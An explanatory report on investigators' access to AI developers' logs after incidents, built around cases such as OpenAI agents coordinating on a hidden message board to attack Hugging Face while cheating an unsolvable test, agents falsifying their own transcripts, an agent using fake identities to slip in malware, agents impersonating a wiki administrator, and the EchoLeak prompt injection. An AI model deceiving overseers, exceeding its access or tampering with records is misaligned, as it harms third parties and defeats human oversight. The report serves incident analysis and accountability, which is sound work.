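# Access of AI Incident Investigators to Developers' Raw Logs and Data

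## What is an AI incident analysis body, and what counts as access to raw logs?

An AI incident analysis body is a public or private organisation that works out how and why an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Some are non-profits and some are parts of government, and companies that develop AI systems also do this work on their own products. Most of the evidence needed for this work is on the developer's servers.

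The problem is clearest with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, visiting websites or filling in forms. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents it found in which a Claude model had reached the internet and then got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Investigators can tell from traces on a victim's machines that an intruder came in, but they need the test records to learn what instructions the model was working from and what it reasoned before it acted.

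A smaller case from October 2026 shows the same gap. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article in The Insider that draws on Bloomberg, reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a police website to send a false tip in a murder case. The tip claimed that its writer remembered a person in the area who fitted the description, and the fields for name and contact details were blank. Philadelphia police made the case public, but an investigator who wants to know why the model wrote the tip has to go to Anthropic.

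### Incidents and hazards

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call an AI incident "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

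- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so near misses count as hazards. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has produced a hazard if it touches nothing outside, and an incident if it gets into another company's servers. The records of the two events may look alike until the last few steps, so an analysis body has good reason to want both.

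The OECD has clarified that its definition covers two kinds of harm that matter for agents: harm that arises when several AI systems interact, and harm during development, before any customer has the product. Without the second, the definition would exclude much of what happened in 2026, since the breaches at both Anthropic and OpenAI began in the companies' own tests. The OECD also has a narrower category, the serious AI incident, for deaths, serious harm to health and other harm on that scale. Laws that oblige companies to report incidents tend to focus on severe cases like these. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases (McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

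### Who reports, who collects and who analyses

Reporting, collecting and analysing are separate jobs that are easily confused. Reporting means telling somebody that an incident happened. Collecting means gathering and keeping data about the incident before the analyst sees it. The collector may be the developer, a regulator, a reporting hub or a database. Analysing means working out the cause. A root-cause analysis identifies the design, training or management decisions behind the immediate failure (e.g. the agent found an unsecured system).

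In the Philadelphia case, the police made the incident public, while Anthropic held the model's records and did the analysis. This division is common because the people who notice an incident often know little about the system that caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that users, outside testers and companies that build on a model can file reports, but the developer may have information they lack, such as how the system works and what the model wrote while reasoning.

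The bodies that analyse incidents today differ mostly in how much access they have to that information. Public databases have the least. The AI Incident Database grew out of work that McGregor began in 2018. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on publicly available sources, as *Name it to tame it* explains. Both can sort incidents by sector or type of harm, but they do not hold the logs, so in most cases they cannot determine much about the cause.

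Non-profit evaluators get closer, by agreement with the developers. The best known is METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks unaided, including dangerous ones. In 2026 it also began investigating incidents. Government institutes have so far worked by agreement too. The UK's AI Security Institute works with developers on a voluntary basis and has no statutory power, according to a parliamentary committee cited in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

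Regulators can demand information where a statute lets them, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse it in depth. Official status also does not guarantee access to the evidence. After Anthropic disclosed the police tip and other incidents, the Super Intelligence Force, the new US office for AI oversight, issued a statement. As quoted in The Insider, the statement relayed what the company had told the office about whether the activity had stopped.

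The United States has no investigation board dedicated to AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of an incident such as OpenAI's. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would create a five-member board. We found no such board in any other country, and in October 2026 around 400 scientists were still asking for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

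### Raw logs and six levels of access

Raw logs are the unedited machine records of what an AI system received, reasoned, did and got back, with times and identifiers. A transcript is the log of one run of one agent, from its instructions to its last action. It usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This is often the best clue to why an agent did something, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

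"Access to raw logs" can mean that the records are unedited or that the analyst is free to choose which records to read. Outside investigators had only the first kind of access when they examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the chains of thought. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems for more. It therefore helps to split access into levels.

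1. A written summary. The analyst reads the developer's account and nothing underneath it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's own report (a review of risks in general rather than of one incident, but the access was of this kind).
2. Records that the developer chooses. OpenAI began by giving the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which it said came from a search for signs of intrusion.
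3. Further datasets on request. The same investigators asked for the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI supplied it.
4. Direct search of the developer's systems. The analyst decides what to look for and runs the search. METR wants investigators to be able to run automated classifiers over training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.
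5. The ability to rerun the model. The analyst puts the same model into a similar situation and sees whether it does the same thing again. METR asks for this too; in the Hugging Face case the outside investigators could not query the main model.
6. A legal power to preserve and compel. The holder has to keep the records and produce them, willing or not. The US National Transportation Safety Board has this power over aircraft operators.

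The first five are roughly in order of depth, though an analyst could well run a model without having seen any logs of the incident. Ezell and colleagues say that rerunning the model could require the same model version and runtime environment, and perhaps the scaffolding, which is the code that passes inputs to the model and connects it to its tools. They suggest that developers could provide this on their own premises or through a specially built interface.

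A developer can choose to grant any of those five on its own terms. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact material before publication. It redacted nothing, and METR states that its own conclusions did not change. METR took on the work before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and it expects different terms in future. Voluntary access can grow, but it lasts only as long as the developer keeps agreeing to it. An outside body that is refused access can do little except say so publicly, if its contract allows that.

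Unlike the other five, the legal power still applies when the holder refuses access, but it doesn't settle how much the analyst gets to see. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony, usually enforced by a court, and an order for "documents" could yield only summaries. Whether it would also let an investigator search a log store or run an unreleased model depends on how the law is drafted. A body with strong legal powers could in principle learn less than an investigator who is invited in and helped by an engineer.

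Investigators need a duty to preserve logs as well as a power to compel access, since that power is of little use once the logs are gone. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for longer when it detected violations of its usage policies or the law required it. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. If investigators spend the first two months negotiating access, part of the record may already have been deleted under the developer's routine retention schedule.

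### Cooperation or compulsion

One view is that cooperation gets an investigator better data sooner. Raw logs need explaining, and the Hugging Face investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets they were reading. They published four weeks after agreeing the terms. A contested legal demand seems unlikely to move that quickly or to come with nine people willing to talk.

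McGregor also worries that the firms that best understand their failures have a reason not to document them, because a detailed and honest account would help a plaintiff's lawyer. He proposes a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than to punish. This is a strong argument against using legal powers carelessly. But his concern is liability in court, which a statute can address separately by limiting what investigators pass on.

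The opposing view is that whoever selects the evidence shapes the finding, even if nobody lies. Transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion will include few agents that had the same opportunity to intrude but didn't, so someone who read only those transcripts could easily overestimate how common the behaviour was. A developer can also narrow an inquiry by limiting the dates, systems and questions that investigators may cover. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement with the company excluded its safeguards.

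Arnold and Llerena objected that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Critics cited by SC Media similarly complain of conflicts of interest, since AI companies now largely run the investigations of their own breaches. A year before Arnold and Llerena, Ezell and colleagues had warned that developers have the fullest data but poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that outsiders cannot check an analysis that stays inside the company.

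Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel evidence and also work with outside experts like METR, with clear triggers for opening a case and legal protection for some confidential information. METR relies on agreements with developers and is asking for much more access than it has had so far. People mainly disagree about whether a developer's engineers would be more guarded with investigators who had legal power to compel evidence, and whether a developer would keep opening its records voluntarily when the findings could seriously harm it.

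The answers matter for speed, independence and the quality of the analysis, but may have different implications for each. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence on the second prediction, because OpenAI publicly admitted that its models carried out the attack before it gave any outsiders access.

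## Which records explain an AI incident, and who holds them?

Once investigators have access, whether by invitation or by law, the records they need depend on what could have caused the incident. Ezell and colleagues' framework for AI agents links possible causes to the records that would confirm them or rule them out. It borrows from "human factors" methods, which aviation accident analysts use to trace a crash from the last mistake back to the conditions and management decisions that made it likely. The framework groups causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

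### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same whatever someone uses it for. They include the training data, the feedback that shapes the model, the learning methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A fault in one of these can produce a class of incidents. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone able to compare the old and new prompts would have found the cause quickly.

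Faults in training are harder to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. OpenAI presumably had all the relevant records, so even full access doesn't guarantee an answer.

Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had on a particular occasion. For example, a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may hit a lookup limit and give generic advice instead. Problems can also come from a vague request, more access to a user's machine than the task needs, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

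Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrate them with a coding assistant adding the payment service Stripe to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation). It might misread what a subscription is and never write the code for recurring billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (action). The term covers flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output or behaviour, and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

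These causes form a chain, with the cognitive error closest to the harm. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for such text is a system factor, and the agent's compliance is a cognitive error. The developer can add a filter, and whoever deploys the agent can block the site, but investigators who stop at the agent's compliance would miss both repairs.

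### Which record tests which cause

Ezell and colleagues name three classes of record. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including any filters and any second model that checks the first one's work. System documentation and access cover training methods, a change log for each version, the scaffolding code and the ability to run the system. Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example). The table below is a shortened version of their table matching records to causes.

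| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | no | no |
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | no | yes | no |
| Logs of the scaffolding | yes | no | no |
| Chain of thought, responses and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Times, identifiers and other log metadata | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation and change logs | yes | no | no |
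| Model version, settings and access to the running model | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | no | yes | no |

A user who hands over every prompt and every detail of the tools involved helps investigators only with the contextual factors. Evidence of cognitive errors comes from the chain of thought, the agent's actions, the metadata and the model itself, and the developer or the company that deployed the agent holds most of it. The table reflects three researchers' judgement, and some cells are open to dispute. For example, it lists outside information as a "no" under cognitive errors, but it's hard to see how anyone could show that an agent misread an email without having the email.

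Users have some information that developers lack, such as which accounts they gave the agent access to, how they had set up their browser and what software was on their machine. A browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details, as many software companies do after a crash.

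Without records this detailed, different failures can look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which the same autonomous vehicle had two accidents with similar harms. Unexpected braking led to one, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. A public database could easily list both as collisions with the same technical cause, and an engineer who relied on it wouldn't know which part of the system to fix.

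### EchoLeak: what the public advisories leave open

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the model behind Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would explain how and why Copilot followed the instructions.

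An outsider can conclude from those advisories that the scaffolding failed twice, first by not catching the malicious email and then by letting confidential data leave. The design of those defences isn't public, so the outsider can't tell whether a filter was missing, badly built or switched off. The contextual factor was the malicious request that the attacker had got into an inbox Copilot could read, but little is publicly known about what such an email must contain to work.

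The cognitive error is the least certain part. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. If it confused them, clearer labels on outside text might solve the problem. If it didn't, labels would help much less, and Microsoft would have to examine how training had taught the model to rank instructions.

Three sets of records would settle most of this. Activity logs with the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs would show how the attack got past each defence. The model's reasoning would help investigators decide between the two explanations, though written reasoning isn't always reliable. Documentation and change logs for the defences and the later patch would help them judge whether Microsoft had closed off this type of attack or only the version the researchers reported. Without that documentation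 and those logs, outsiders have to trust that the patch is adequate.

### What METR wants beyond the logs

Ezell and colleagues wrote before the breaches of 2026. On 28 July that year, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR called for more in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. In a report that May, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment, fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

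METR wants an investigation to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident and whether copies of the model colluded. It also wants to know what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. Investigators can answer some of these questions from ordinary logs, and METR's requests are most extensive for the others.

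The most basic request is for complete transcripts, because an excerpt that begins with the break-in can't show when an agent gave up on its assigned task or what it had tried first. METR would also accept access to the test environments, so that investigators could reconstruct the incident themselves.

Being able to run the models matters because a transcript records only one course of events. METR asks whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, which no log can show. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that a model may take a harmful action for a benign reason, and that follow-up work on alarming behaviour in the published research has largely turned up benign explanations. An investigator who can rerun the model can add, say, an explicit ban on touching outside systems and count how often the agent still touches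 them. If the behaviour disappears, unclear instructions become a much more likely cause.

Staff interviews can reveal decisions that the agent was never told about. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes cyber tests in which Irregular, an outside evaluator, mistakenly gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models internet access. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute that same summer, staff provided access on purpose. The agents' logs could look much the same in both cases, since each would show a working connection. An investigator would have to ask the people who set up the test, or read their emails, to learn whether the access was intentional.

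Investigators can search the training data to count situations similar to the incident, and might also learn whether the model was rewarded for behaving the same way. A match would still leave doubt about the cause, because a model can be trained on thousands of such situations without learning the habit from them. METR therefore says that the most thorough investigations would benefit from ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. These tests come closest to proving a cause, but they are also likely to be the most expensive item on the list, and outsiders would almost certainly need the developer's computers to run them.

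METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. It is still unclear how much of the list developers will grant. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is now also looking into Anthropic's incidents, so there will soon be a second case to help answer that question.

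### How long the records last

Developers may also delete records during a long investigation. Under the terms that Ezell and colleagues read in May 2025, Anthropic kept records for 30 days by default and could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, though under a zero-retention contract there were normally no records to keep. These terms may have changed since. Any such extension depends on somebody noticing a problem, so if nobody flags an incident in the first month, its records are deleted along with the ordinary traffic.

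Detection can be very fast. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But in the incidents that had become public by early August 2026, Transformer found that detection had taken at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months. These incidents all happened during cyber tests, and customer terms don't show how long a developer keeps the logs of its own tests. Anthropic still had the records it needed when it looked for them in July. For an ordinary customer's agent, a two-month delay would have exceeded the default 30-day retention period.

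If nobody orders preservation, the investigator loses the prompts, the outside text, the chain of thought and the record of actions. Change logs and system documentation would probably survive, because developers need them for their own work. The investigator could then show that a version of the model had a weak filter, but could hardly show that the filter contributed to the incident. The attacker may also have taken down the web page that carried the injection. If the developer has withdrawn that version of the model, the investigator can't rerun it either.

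Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs further investigation. They also recommend keeping logs longer in risky settings, even before anyone reports a problem, such as when agents help with financial decisions, buy things through users' accounts or view material about weapons. They suggest strict eligibility rules for zero-retention contracts. These rules could at least reduce misuse by customers whose activity leaves no record.

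Storing activity logs for longer costs money and puts users' privacy at risk, since the logs can contain personal information. These are serious objections to keeping everything for years, but they are much weaker when applied to the records of a known incident, which may involve one customer and a few days of activity. An order to preserve records can't recover those already deleted, so the default retention period has to be longer than it usually takes to notice an incident.

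### Evidence outside the developer

Outside evidence can fill some of these gaps and give investigators something to compare with the developer's logs. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, but argues that investigators should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input because a capable agent may be able to tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

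The victim is often the first to hold such evidence. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It had established the scale and length of the attack without OpenAI's help, and had contacted the FBI, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realised this at least a week after the first problematic behaviour.

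A count of actions on a server doesn't show how many agents took them or what instructions the agents had, and it reveals very little about motive. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and transcripts that the attack served mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. An intruder would probably search many of the same files for either purpose, so Hugging Face would have had trouble telling which one the agents had. Hugging Face also couldn't see the other victims. OpenAI later disclosed compromised credentials on four more platforms.

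The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed, because it had run the agents itself. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026 it detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Cyber Daily reports that an investigation began within an hour. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted in Willison's (2026) *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, nobody was harmed.

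The worst of these runs shows how much detail a tester's own records can contain. According to Transformer, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone else pointed out that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainers could have seen the suspicious accounts and the edits, but they could not have known that the agent was considering another identity.

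AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem, while the Hugging Face investigators took four weeks. The comparison is rough because the Hugging Face investigators had far more material to read, but AISI also didn't have to agree any terms before opening its own logs.

AISI could also describe the test conditions first-hand. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI's technical paper lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the open internet access, and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents were not allowed to do online. To find out how far training contributed, AISI would need records that only Anthropic and OpenAI have. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 don't prove that it is the more dangerous model, since the split between models depends partly on how many runs each had.

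Experts disagree about which kind of cause mattered most. Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American, says "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. On this view, the cause was largely the choices of the people who set up the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful, which would suggest a cause in how the models were trained. AISI's logs fit either view. Rerunning the tests with clear prohibitions and searching the training data would do more to settle the question.

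AISI's independence from the developers was also limited, because it was investigating a test it had designed. Anyone who doubts its account has to ask AISI for the logs, just as they would ask a developer.

Some evidence is public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information, to look for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. It argues that tests alone can't supply this evidence, since behaviour in a test may not occur in real-world settings.

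An old German-language wiki provided evidence of this kind. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over the site and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. From 26 May, some of the edits appeared to come from one of the site's administrators, because the agents had made an account with the administrator's name but replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The case became public only in early September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it.

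Outsiders could therefore learn from the wiki that agents were cooperating, what they wrote to each other and when they began to pose as a person, but not why they posed as one. The website that documented the case, which Moody quotes, says that the agents impersonated the administrator "for unknown reasons". The best place to look for those reasons is the agents' chains of thought from late May, if OpenAI has kept them.

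## What happened when OpenAI supplied the data for an outside investigation?

The report by Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the most detailed public record so far of an investigation based on supplied data. It describes what OpenAI gave the investigators and when, and how their conclusions changed as more data arrived.

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages for the others in Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came to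 communicate this way. Within hours they could calculate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company, mainly to look for information about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

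### The terms

In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, would assess how the models had behaved and publish their terms along with their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym tests contributed. The first six resemble questions from METR's own plan for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The request was fair, since the impossible tasks turned out to be the reason many agents cheated, but the answer also shifts part of the blame from the model to the test.

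Under METR's plan, the investigators would not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. This left out most of what Ezell and colleagues call system factors. The investigators could establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but they couldn't carry out a full root-cause analysis.

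The investigators could study the logs only while they were in the building, according to The Indian Express. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test their explanations by rerunning the model.

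METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, because they had far more text than three people could read. OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity content blocked some of the analysis at first, so the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

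OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR and Redwood could tell readers whether important material was missing, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. One gap they note is in the description of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, information that anyone looking for a cause in training would want.

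OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. The accuracy of a paraphrase depends on how well the investigators understood the original, and the agents' reasoning was often hard to follow. In one paraphrased passage, an agent celebrates being able to intercept a command, apparently the one that would submit its own work for testing. The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that the agent may instead have hoped to intercept commands from the scorer. Readers can't judge which interpretation is right because the published report doesn't include the agent's own words.

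### Three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and they had more evidence each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
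| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | How the large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators received it late on the last day of the first visit, so they had very little time to use it before they submitted a draft on 1 August. Two days later they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for the data they would need to be more certain of having seen all the relevant activity. They made the request optional and said they were happy to publish sooner if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying that assembling the complete data would take substantially longer.

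After the second visit, the investigators reported that their 285 transcripts seemed to hold only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. On 12 August it invited them back to look at a more complete set of 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. Of these, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found them with a simple text search of the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the location of the message board.

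OpenAI had already used the same location as one of the signs of intrusion when it picked the earlier transcripts, so it knew what to search for well before mid-August. Retrieving more than a thousand very long transcripts may have been a lot of work for staff who were still investigating the incident themselves. But investigators with direct access to the logs could probably have run this search in the first week, without waiting for OpenAI to decide it was worth doing.

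Even the final set was less complete than full raw logs. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate those times, mostly from moments when an agent happened to see the current time.

Other evidence no longer existed. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage in Artifactory. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software, and it says the switch erased everything on that board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, that of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps in between. OpenAI was repairing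 a fault several days before the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no sign that it was trying to hide anything. A duty to preserve evidence that begins when a company learns of an incident might not have saved the messages.

### How the conclusions changed

On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. They had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. The name usually referred to an agent that had taken over the notes of the board's founder and then sent out hundreds of assignments, many of them for research into ways of fooling the scorer. Because the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message, and from that work out how the projects had started and who was running them.

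They also learned on that visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. An earlier search for deception had missed this. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that it took them until the last day to understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves.

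OpenAI could have ended the exercise after the second visit. If it had, the investigators would presumably have published with a clear warning that most of the activity was missing, but readers would have learned much less about how the agents were organised and nothing about the falsified commands. OpenAI didn't have to offer the third visit, which supports its claim to have cooperated but also means that two of the most important findings depended on a decision by the company under investigation.

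The investigators received too much data to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk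 told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". The investigators noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

The investigators say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. They ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set of transcripts, and say they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. They needed more time with the logs they had, and a legal right to more logs wouldn't have given them that on its own. Under the agreement, they could read the logs only on days when OpenAI had invited them in.

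### What was out of scope

OpenAI said it started the window on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts support the end date as far as Hugging Face is concerned. Fortune (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July, which is narrower than the agreed window, but virtually all the transcripts came from that week.

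Those dates and the seven questions left out a good deal:

- agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which went back to May;
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- whether the agents had hacked other organisations, except as a step towards Hugging Face;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs;
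- whether the research model had contributed to public models, for example by generating training data for them.

The second item is probably the most serious. OpenAI said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had obtained administrator permissions on a cluster of machines running Artifactory by 19 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the outside investigation had covered "only a small part" of what went on. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is probably more important for understanding how severe the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. The investigators found no agent that had erased its past actions from its transcript by 13 July, but they couldn't rule out that some did so later, with the extra access.

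### Criticism and replies

Shlegeris's criticism carries some weight because his own organisation took part. The journalists Jackson and Ford (2026) make a broader complaint in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. They credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers, but point out that there were only three and that they had six days. They accept that there could be legitimate reasons for a narrow scope. They object that the company that built the model and let it escape also decided who investigated and what the investigators saw.

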